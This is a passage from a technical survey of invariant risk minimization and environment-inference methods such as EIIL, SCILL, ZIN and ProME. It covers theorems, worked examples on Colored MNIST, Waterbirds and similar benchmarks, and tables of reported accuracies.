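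Under the theorem, a predictor that meets the IRM constraint in the training groups also meets it in every possible group, provided that the training groups are in "linear general position". This requires more than $d - r + d/r$ groups and, for every nonzero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e] \Big\}_{e} > d - r$$

where $\varepsilon^e$ is the noise in the label.

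If a predictor's coefficients differ from the ideal ones by $x$, the vector for group $e$ in this condition is half the gradient of that group's squared loss. The IRM constraint allows nonzero gradients only in directions that the representation discards, and a matrix of rank $r$ discards $d - r$ dimensions. If the gradients span more dimensions than that, they cannot all lie in the discarded directions, so the wrong predictor violates the constraint in at least one group.

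The extra $d/r$ groups are included because the condition must hold for every $x$ at once. With that many groups, the condition fails only in exceptional cases, such as when some groups are mixtures of others. A mixture's gradient is an average of the gradients of the groups it combines, so it adds no new direction.

For ten inputs, the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 7 groups if the representation has rank 5 and more than 19 if it has rank 1. The Colored MNIST images have 392 inputs, so a linear model of rank 1 would require more than 783 groups. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two groups were often enough in their experiments. For example, the three-variable regression in the previous section has $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the theorem requires more than three groups, but two were enough to rule out every predictor except $X_1$ and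 the constant 0. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a similar condition for nonlinear representations but could not.

### One more group than there are spurious dimensions

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a sharper count for classification, and also shows what goes wrong below it. In its model, the label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise, and it generates two sets of features:

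$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The core features $z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance in every group. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ are spurious, and their mean $\mu_e$ and variance depend on the group. The model takes an invertible function of both as input and trains on unlimited data from each of $E$ groups.

Suppose this function and the representation are linear. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every informative predictor that meets the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$ and the group means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features meets the constraint and gives a lower loss than the best predictor based on the core features alone. Since IRM minimizes the loss subject to this constraint, it selects a predictor that uses spurious features.

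Two spurious features that each fail the constraint can have a sum that satisfies it. Suppose an X-ray has two spurious features, brightness and contrast, and one core feature with mean $y$. All three have variance 1, and half of the patients have the disease. Brightness and contrast have means $2y$ and $y$ at hospital 1, and $y$ and $2y$ at hospital 2. The best coefficient for each feature, in log-odds, is twice its mean divided by its variance. For brightness this is 4 at hospital 1 and 2 at hospital 2, so brightness fails the constraint, and so does contrast. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 at both hospitals, so its best coefficient is 3 at both and it satisfies the constraint.

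The sum alone classifies 98.3% of patients correctly at each hospital, compared with 84.1% for the core feature. At a new hospital where the two means are $-2y$ and $-y$, the sum classifies 1.7% of patients correctly.

The trick works because a line passes through any two points. The points $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ lie on the line where brightness plus contrast equals 3. If a third training hospital had means of $2y$ and $2y$, its point would be off that line, and no weighted sum of brightness and contrast would have the same mean at all three. With equal variances, $d_e$ group means always lie on a common hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a line, and $d_e + 1$ means usually do not. (If the variances differ, the same argument applies to each mean divided by its variance.)

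A predictor that uses only spurious features, like the sum in this example, does not always beat the core features. The paper proves that it has lower error in each training group where its ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher than that of the core features, unless one label is much more common than the other. In the example, the ratio is 2.12 for the sum and 1 for the core features. According to the paper, this condition is likely to be common when there are far fewer groups than spurious dimensions.

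With 10 core and 100 spurious features, the new theorem requires more than 100 groups, and the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 111. A developer with X-rays from five hospitals has far fewer than either requires. But the requirement depends on how many spurious dimensions vary, not on how many pixels the image has. In Colored MNIST only the colour varies, so two groups meet the requirement.

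### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear representations, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that looks invariant in training and acts like ERM elsewhere. For each label in each training group, the paper draws a ball around the average spurious features, large enough to hold nearly all of the corresponding examples. $\phi$ returns only the core features inside the balls and every feature outside them, where the classifier uses the features as ERM would.

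Suppose there are 100 spurious features with variance 1, and the balls around the training means have a radius of 14.1. By the paper's bound, at most about one training example in 270,000 falls outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. If the means in a new group are 20 away from every training mean, a typical shift of two standard deviations per feature, nearly all of the new examples are about 22 away from each centre. This puts them outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM predictor. If the training groups resemble one another and the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough in the new group, the predictor's error rate there is about 97.5% or higher.

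This result shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on groups that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The predictor also differs from the invariant one almost only where there are no training data, so no objective computed from those data could reliably rule it out. Whether a real network would learn something similar depends on its architecture and optimiser, which the theorem does not cover.

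According to the paper, ERM should do about as well as IRM if the training groups cover the possible groups well enough to prevent this failure. That does not follow if the groups cover only the possible inputs. In the digit-and-colour example, both training groups contain every combination of digit and colour, yet ERM fails when the colours are reversed and exact IRM does not.

### When two groups are enough

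Kamath and colleagues prove that any two groups with different colour error rates are enough to identify all the invariant predictors in the digit-and-colour example. They extend this to any data with finitely many possible inputs and labels, as long as the probabilities in each group are an analytic function of some underlying parameters. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere. Under these conditions, almost any two groups are enough for exact IRM, which allows any classifier on top of $\phi$.

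This is because finitely many inputs can be sorted into classes in only finitely many ways. If a sorting is not invariant, the probability that its average labels agree in two randomly chosen groups is zero. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, so a search can find a combination that is not invariant but whose average labels happen to agree, as it did with brightness plus contrast. Kamath and colleagues' proof for infinitely many inputs therefore needs a continuum of training groups, and they leave open whether a finite number could be enough.

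Without the smoothness condition, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion even from infinitely many groups. In one counterexample, the groups lie along a path. On the first quarter of the path, the digit's error rate stays at 10% while the colour's rises from 0 to 30%. After that, the colour's error rate stays at 30% while the digit's rises towards 100%. A developer who saw every group on the first quarter would conclude that the digit is invariant, which is true for those groups but not for the rest of the path.

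IRM can also identify the invariant predictors and then choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct data with two features that are each invariant alone but not together. The second feature is sometimes 0, which is uninformative, and how often varies by group, as with a medical test that is inconclusive more often at some hospitals. Predicting from the first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every group, while predicting from the second gives a loss that varies from 0.455 to 0.50 across groups. If the second feature is rarely 0 in the training groups, IRM picks it, although in the worst group it does no better than always predicting 0.

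### False solutions to the scalar penalty

The results for two groups concern exact IRM. IRMv1 approximates a scalar version, in which the classifier can only multiply the output of $\phi$ by a number. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether non-invariant predictors could satisfy this weaker condition and also have a low loss. Kamath and colleagues found such predictors in the digit-and-colour example, after changing only the error rates.

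In their version the digit is wrong 10% of the time in every group, and the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training group and 25% in the other. The models minimise half the squared error, so the best output for an image is its average label, which lies between −1 and 1. The table gives each predictor's output for an image whose digit indicates the label 1, and its loss in the two training groups and in a new group where the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

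| Predictor | Output if the colour agrees | Output if it disagrees | Loss, colour error 20% | Loss, colour error 25% | Loss, colour error 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scalar version relies on the colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss when the colours are reversed. The first three predictors all choose the label that the digit indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in every group, and relying on the colour makes their confidence less reliable without changing their accuracy.

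Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out exactly where the false solution comes from. Write the predictor as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the digit and $x_2$ the colour. Let $a$ be the digit's correlation with the label, here 0.8, and $b$ the colour's, which is 0.6 in one training group and 0.5 in the other. The gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a b = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

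This has to hold for both values of $b$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$, which gives the constant 0 and the exact IRM predictor. But the equation also holds if $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and then

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

With $a = 0.8$, these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331. The positive sign gives the scalar version's predictor in the table. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, meaning the digit is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, so the problem does not arise there.

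The false solution passes because the gradient in each group is an average over all images, so errors at different outputs can cancel.

| Image | Output | Average label, colour error 20% | Average label, colour error 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with digit | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Colour disagrees | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The output is slightly too high for the many images where the colour agrees and much too low for the few where it disagrees. Multiplying every output by the same number would reduce the error on one set of images and increase it on the other. The two effects cancel, so the gradient is zero in both groups. A test that is applied to each output separately, such as Wald and colleagues' requirement that scores be calibrated in every group, would reject this predictor.

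Adding more groups or increasing the penalty does not help. The gradient is a linear function of the colour's error rate, so if it is zero in two groups, it is zero in all of them. The scalar version still arrives at the false solution as long as the colour's error rate is below 28% in every training group. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the false one and relies increasingly on the colour.

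Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates, using 100 random settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same loss in the reversed group, so IRMv1 lost the advantage it has on the original task. It did worse than ERM in a variant where colour was the invariant feature and the network processed digit and colour separately. These results are evidence against the scalar penalty but not against exact IRM, though Kamath and colleagues say that finding a practical algorithm for richer classifiers is still an open problem.

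### How much data each method needs

With finite data, even a truly invariant feature has slightly different error rates in different groups, so a strict test rejects it. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three training groups in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time. When they changed the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour's by similar amounts, the scalar version returned the constant 0. IRMv1 behaved much as before with a moderate $\lambda$, but collapsed abruptly to 0 as $\lambda$ grew. A developer therefore has to tolerate some violation of invariance, but can tolerate less as the data grow.

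Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse a version of IRM that allows a total penalty of up to about $\varepsilon$. They compare the number of examples that ERM and IRM need to succeed with probability $1 - \delta$ when choosing among $|H|$ candidate predictors:

$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

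$L$ and $L'$ are upper limits on the loss and its gradient. The ERM formula guarantees a loss within $\nu$ of the lowest possible on the training mixture, while the IRM formula guarantees coefficients within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal invariant ones, so halving that distance takes 16 times as much data.

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If some features are effects of the label, or share an unobserved cause with it, ERM generally stays biased however much data it has, while IRM approaches the ideal predictor. The guarantee for IRM assumes linear or polynomial data and a version of general position. The number of groups IRM needs grows like the number of inputs raised to the polynomial's degree, so a quadratic relationship with ten inputs requires on the order of 100 groups.

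Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, the digit determines the label, and colour correlates with the label because of how images are selected for the dataset. The anticausal version is the original, in which the label affects the colour. In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was randomly flipped, so digit and colour together give more information about the label than the digit alone. The hybrid version combines the anticausal and confounded mechanisms. The table gives error rates in the reversed test group, averaged over ten runs.

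| Version | Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47.3% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| | IRM | 42.8% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| Anticausal | ERM | 78.0% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| | IRM | 77.1% | 60.4% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | ERM | 65.2% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| | IRM | 65.6% | 59.3% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | ERM | 65.4% | 62.1% | 59.7% |
| | IRM | 67.0% | 51.5% | 32.8% |

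With 1,000 examples, IRM does no better than ERM in the last three versions. The same two training groups are enough for IRM to do better once there are 10,000 examples, and its advantage grows with more. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using only data from the training groups, so the gains do not come from tuning on the test group. In the confounded version, though, IRM's error of 44.9% is only a little better than guessing.

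Ahuja and colleagues also suggest why IRM fails to beat ERM on some benchmarks. Many of those datasets, they suggest, contain human-labelled images and so are close to covariate shift, where the theory predicts no clear advantage for either method. They add that the groups' representations have to overlap, and they might not if one group contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches. They expect IRM to help most when the groups overlap and ERM models trained on each group separately disagree a lot.

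### When the core features already determine the label

In the covariate-shift version, the digit determines the label, so once we know the digit, neither the colour nor the group adds information about the label. Digit and colour together therefore satisfy the invariance assumption, as the digit alone does, and the IRM constraint does not exclude the colour.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that ERM uses a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that predicts the label in training, even when it isn't needed. In the model, a core feature $Z$ always equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and a shortcut $S$ usually does. The score is $w_Z Z + w_S S$. Raising $w_S$ slightly above 0 lowers the logistic loss, because it makes the model more confident on the examples where $S$ is right, which are the majority. With a standard penalty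 on large weights, Li proves that $0 < w_S < w_Z$. The score therefore always has the same sign as $Z$, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any group.

That safety depends on the shortcut keeping the same two values. Suppose the score is $Z + 0.5S$ and in a new group $S$ is 10 or −10. An example with $Z = 1$ and $S = -10$ scores −4, so the model gets it wrong. The IRM constraint doesn't prevent this, because the score was as good in every training group as one that uses $Z$ alone.

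Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) propose a remedy for this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Among the predictors that meet the IRM constraint and have a low training loss, they choose the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. If $S$ matches the label 90% of the time and the labels are balanced, the pair $(Z, S)$ carries 1.47 bits and $Z$ alone carries 1 bit. Both predict the label perfectly, so the method drops $S$. In practice it penalises the representation's variance, which is easier to compute than the entropy.

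The guarantee is for linear classification, and it requires the core features in new groups to stay within the training groups' range. The remedy also works only if the shortcut $S$ sometimes differs from the label in training. If $S$ always matched the label, it would carry 1 bit and predict perfectly, so neither invariance nor entropy would give a reason to choose $Z$ over $S$.

### When training drops a shortcut

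Li also studies a core feature that is sometimes wrong. Let $\gamma$ be its correlation with the label and $\bar\rho$ the shortcut's average correlation with the label over the training groups. ERM predicts from the core feature when $\bar\rho < \gamma$ and from only the shortcut when $\bar\rho > \gamma$. In the original digit-and-colour example, the correlations are 0.5 for the digit and 0.7 for the colour, so ERM predicts from the colour. It predicts from the digit in Kamath and colleagues' version, where they are 0.8 and 0.55.

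More data from the same groups make the switch to the shortcut more certain. Li shows that when $\bar\rho > \gamma$, a learner that picks whichever of the two rules does better on $n$ examples will pick the shortcut with probability at least $1 - e^{-n(\bar\rho - \gamma)^2/8}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\bar\rho = 0.7$, this is over 99% at 1,000 examples. In a new group, the shortcut's extra error is $(\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}})/2$, where $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is its correlation with the label in that group, so the shortcut does harm only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$.

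For invariance penalties, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the weight that remains on a feature after training. It contains both kinds of penalty described in the previous section, with strength $\lambda_2$ for the kind that can remove a feature and $\lambda_4$ for the kind that only shrinks it:

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

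Here $\gamma$ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment, not Li's correlation, and $m$ measures how sharply the ordinary loss curves. With $m = 1$ and no penalty, the earlier spurious feature ($a = 0.6$, $\gamma = 0.7$, $\mu = 0.1$) has a weight of 0.5. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 5 makes the weight exactly 0. Raising $\lambda_4$ to 5 instead reduces it to 0.11, and raising $\lambda_4$ to 100 reduces it to 0.007. IRM's penalty is mainly of the $\lambda_4$ kind.

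Wang and colleagues also consider features that are unstable separately but stable in combination. In one experiment, two features varied between groups but their sum did not, and a third feature was a shortcut. Penalties applied to each feature separately removed the stable pair along with the shortcut. Penalties based on how the features vary together kept the pair and suppressed the shortcut, but the researchers had to supply that information themselves, because the training groups alone do not determine it. In the X-ray example, brightness plus contrast also looked stable at the two training hospitals, and only data from a third hospital could show that it was not.

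## Inferring the groups when none are recorded

IRM and similar methods require training data divided into groups. Often nobody recorded the groups, or nobody knows which division of the data matters. Environment inference constructs groups from the inputs and labels alone, so that a developer can then apply one of these methods.

The best-known version is environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues. IRM takes the groups as given and searches for a representation that satisfies the invariance condition, whereas EIIL starts with a fixed model and searches for the groups that most violate the condition.

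### How EIIL chooses groups

The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde f$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to group $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradients as large as possible:

$$\max_q \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde f(x_i), y_i\big) \Big\|$$

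3. Assign each example to a group at random according to its probabilities, and train a new model from scratch on these groups, using IRMv1 or group DRO (which minimises the loss of the worst group).

The search in step 2 takes little compute, because the reference model's outputs don't change and the search adjusts only one number per example. On Waterbirds, inferring the groups added 0.4% to the training time.

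Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the ideal case, in which the reference model relies only on a spurious feature. The two groups that most violate the invariance condition are then the examples where this feature agrees with the label and the examples where it disagrees. The proposition also has a converse. If the groups differ in how often the feature agrees with the label, a model that relies only on that feature violates the condition most.

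With the original groups of Colored MNIST, the probability that a red image has the matching label differs by only 0.1 between the groups. If we instead split the images by whether colour and label agree, this probability is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The digit still predicts the label correctly with probability 0.75 in both groups, because its errors are independent of the colour's errors given the label. With the new groups, IRM therefore penalises the use of colour much more strongly, without penalising the use of the digit.

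The table gives accuracies from Creager and colleagues' experiments. They used IRM in the last step on Colored MNIST and group DRO on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Same method with recorded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed test group | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

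EIIL's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 0.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 points on CivilComments. EIIL was trained without group labels, but Creager and colleagues used them for tuning on CivilComments, because they chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### The reference model has to use the wrong feature

EIIL discards whatever feature the reference model relies on, so it helps only if that feature is the spurious one. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original groups. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed, while ERM did well.

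When few labels are flipped, the digit predicts the label better than the colour does, so the ERM reference model relies on the digit. EIIL then separates the images whose digit agrees with the label from those whose digit doesn't, which makes the digit look spurious. The method can therefore damage a model that was already using the right feature. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule based on colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

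On Waterbirds, the reference model was a network trained for only one pass through the data. Longer training gave worse results, probably because networks learn the background early and later fit the exceptions too. Two newer methods try to avoid choosing when to stop. Kumar trains the network to convergence and then perturbs its inputs. Predictions flip far more often on examples that go against the spurious correlation, since the network fits these individually instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two networks on random halves of the data. When one network is confidently wrong about an example it hasn't trained on, the other is trained to make the same mistake, which strengthens their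 reliance on the spurious feature. Both methods still assume that the rule easiest for a network to learn is the spurious one.

### When the inferred groups are just the labels

Creager and colleagues also describe a simpler way to choose the groups. It sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and, within each bin, makes the two groups' average labels as different as possible. One way is to put all the positive examples in one group and all the negative ones in the other, which makes the averages 1 and 0.

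If every bin follows this pattern, the group is the label. Then no feature that predicts the label imperfectly can be invariant, not even the digit in Colored MNIST. The same is true when the groups are the label-and-background cells of Waterbirds.

The score for each bin depends only on the size of the difference, so swapping the two groups within a bin doesn't change it. A reference model based on colour gives two bins, red and green, and two equally good splits. One split separates the images by label, and the other by whether colour and label agree. The digit is invariant only across the groups of the second split. The gradient in step 2 differs between the two splits if the reference model is calibrated. When the split is by label, the errors on red and green images cancel within each group, so the gradient is zero. When the split is by agreement, the errors add up.

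A reference model that gives every example the same output puts them all in one bin, so they can only be split by label. This happened on CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues grouped comments by whether the reference model classified them correctly. The tuning selected a reference model that always predicted the same class, so the two groups were the toxic comments and the neutral ones. The improvement from 61.6% to 67.0% came from running group DRO on the two classes, so it is not evidence that EIIL can discover hidden groups.

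Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that whenever a method can assign each example to a group freely, as EIIL can, some assignment will make even an invariant feature look unstable.

### Two criteria for inferred groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that inferred groups must meet. The paper assumes that the core and spurious features are independent given the label.

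The label balance criterion requires every group to have the same label proportions. If the proportions differ, the invariance penalty also penalizes core features, by the odds formula given earlier. Chen and colleagues prove that when a method infers groups with differing label proportions from the spurious features and the label, no predictor can satisfy the invariance condition without relying on the spurious features.

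In Waterbirds, a perfect split by whether background and label agree would meet this criterion almost exactly. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the images where background and label agree (1,057 of 4,555) and 23.3% of those where they don't (56 of 240). The recorded backgrounds are much less suitable for an invariance penalty because their base rates are very different. But the balance in the agreement split comes from how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

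The falsity exposure criterion applies to every function $h(x_s)$ of the spurious features. If $P(y \mid h(x_s), g)$ is the same in every group, the criterion requires that $h(x_s)$ carry no information about the label, so that $P(y \mid h(x_s)) = P(y)$. Every spurious correlation must therefore differ between at least two groups. If one is the same in all of them, the best predictor that satisfies the invariance condition will use it.

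Splitting by the reference model's errors can fail this test when there are two spurious features. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the colour matches the label 90% of the time, and a small patch in the corner independently matches it 80% of the time. A reference model that uses both features will follow the colour whenever they conflict, so its errors are exactly the images where the colour is wrong. The patch matches the label 80% of the time in both resulting groups, so it looks invariant, and the penalty removes only the colour.

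### Groups in which the spurious features are useless

Chen and colleagues propose a method called SCILL to meet both criteria. It forms groups in which the reference model's output no longer helps predict the label. Starting with the whole dataset, it compares the reference model's log-odds for positive and negative examples. If the t-statistic for the difference exceeds a set threshold, it splits the data at the median output and repeats the test on each half. It then weights each example by $P(y)/P(y \mid g)$, so that all groups have the same label proportions, and trains with an invariance penalty.

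In the example with the colour and the patch, the ideal groups are the four combinations of the two features. The label is 1 in 97%, 69%, 31% and 3% of the images in these groups. After weighting, it is 1 in half of each group, so neither the colour nor the patch predicts it any more. Chen and colleagues prove that the best predictor under their objective does not depend on the spurious features if the reference model uses only those features and uses them optimally.

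They tested SCILL on a version of Colored MNIST with a colour and a patch, where the best invariant predictor gets 75% accuracy. They also trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap, a common cue in MNLI, no longer indicates the answer. The table gives test accuracies. Every method except ERM uses the IRMv1 penalty.

| Method | Colour and patch, tuned on data like the training data | Colour and patch, tuned on data like the test data | HANS, tuned on data like the training data |
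|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% | 64.9% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| SCILL without weighting | 51.0% | 53.5% | 64.3% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

EIIL's groups on the colour-and-patch task had nearly equal label proportions, so its failure there is evidence for the falsity exposure criterion. SCILL's failure without weighting is evidence for the label balance criterion. Chen and colleagues also gave SCILL the true spurious features and distorted its weights. This lowered its accuracy from 70.2% to 59.4% when they tuned on data like the test data.

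SCILL depends on its reference model as much as EIIL does. If that model uses a core feature, the grouping and weighting will make that feature useless too. For MNLI, Chen and colleagues used a reference model trained on hand-crafted syntactic features, so people had already supplied some knowledge of what was spurious.

### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Lin and colleagues show that this dependence on outside knowledge is unavoidable. They describe two ways to generate the same pooled data:

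- The digit is invariant and wrong 25% of the time. The colour is wrong 20% of the time in one group and 10% in the other.
- The colour is invariant and wrong 15% of the time. The digit is wrong 20% of the time in one group and 30% in the other.

If the groups are equally large, both produce the same proportions of every combination of digit, colour and label. For example, digit and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images in each case. A method that uses only the pooled data can't distinguish the two cases, so it will choose the wrong feature in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features appear.

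They then built an image dataset for each case and reversed the spurious feature at test time.

| Method | Digit is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL therefore succeeds on Colored MNIST because ERM happens to rely more on the spurious feature there. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes the same argument for graph data and finds that two methods for inferring groups did worse than ERM in such a case.

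Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, point out that for any classifier that makes a mistake, someone could define a group consisting only of its mistakes. The worst-group accuracy would then be zero, so no method can guarantee anything better without some restriction on what counts as a group.

The groups people care about usually have more structure than that. Jain and colleagues assume that predictions for a coherent group depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest of the data. They estimate how much each training example affects each validation prediction, use the main pattern in these estimates to define groups, and remove the training examples that hurt the weaker group. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 83.8% on CelebA. These are good results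 on two familiar datasets, but the impossibility result still applies to data where the assumption is false.

### Using other information about the examples

A developer without recorded groups may still know when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers groups from such auxiliary variables instead of from the label. It works under two main conditions. The auxiliary variables must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and for each spurious feature they must allow some split of the data into groups across which that feature's relation to the label changes. The first condition rules out splitting by the label itself.

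On a CelebA task where smiling is correlated with gender, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6% and EIIL's was 50.5%. ZIN reached 67.3% using seven other attributes, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, but only 47.6% using one of them. IRM with gender as the group reached 75.0%. In classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN did better with locations (66.1%) than with climate variables (62.5%). Lin and colleagues' explanation is that climate itself is informative about the label.

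Validation data can also supply group information without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or tuning, compared with 90.9% for the standard version of its method. But the method uses the validation set as a reference, and the paper notes that the groups there are relatively balanced. Each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help identify the bird.

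In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) use EIIL's groups to choose between models rather than train them. They split part of the validation data with EIIL, then by label, and select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group. Within a class, the minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two inferred groups. A poor split does less harm here because it affects only which model the developer picks. They also built a dataset with two spurious features and group labels for only one. Methods that used those labels less also relied less on the two features, so recorded groups may not reveal every spurious correlation.

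### Groups from the geometry of the representation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, take the groups from the network they are training instead of from a separate reference model. After a short period of ERM, they scale every representation to length 1 and average the representations in each class to get a "prototype". Each example then has a margin:

$$s(x, y) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \mu_y\big) - \cos\big(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y}\big)$$

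Here $\mu_y$ is the prototype of the example's own class and $\mu_{1-y}$ is that of the other class. If the network has learned mostly the background, a waterbird on land will be close to the landbird prototype, so its margin will be low. ProME splits the training data at the median margin and continues training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties on the two halves.

The second stage uses group labels. ProME saves several versions of the network during training, freezes all but the last layer of each, and refits that layer on validation data with equal weight on every true group. This refitting is an existing method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). ProME then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the same validation data.

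| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 76.3% |
| XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |

ProME's average is also 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Wang, Li and colleagues took the other methods' scores from published work that used different training procedures, so small differences mean little. Most of ProME's advantage over DFR comes from CivilComments.

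The median split puts most of the exceptions in the low-margin half, but they are still a small minority there. On the Waterbirds training data, the split had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which implies that about 95% of the exceptions were in the low-margin half. But only 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions, so even if all of them were in that half, the background would still match the label in 90% of its images.

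This also limits the theory. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the worst true group's loss is at most the worst inferred group's loss plus $B\rho$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\rho$ measures how much each true group differs from the most similar inferred one. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of the low-margin half, so $\rho$ is at least 0.977. For error rates, $B = 1$, so the bound is at least 0.977 and guarantees almost nothing.

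On Waterbirds, Wang, Li and colleagues also changed one part of the first stage at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer.

| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Groups from margins | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Groups from losses | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margins from a frozen reference model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

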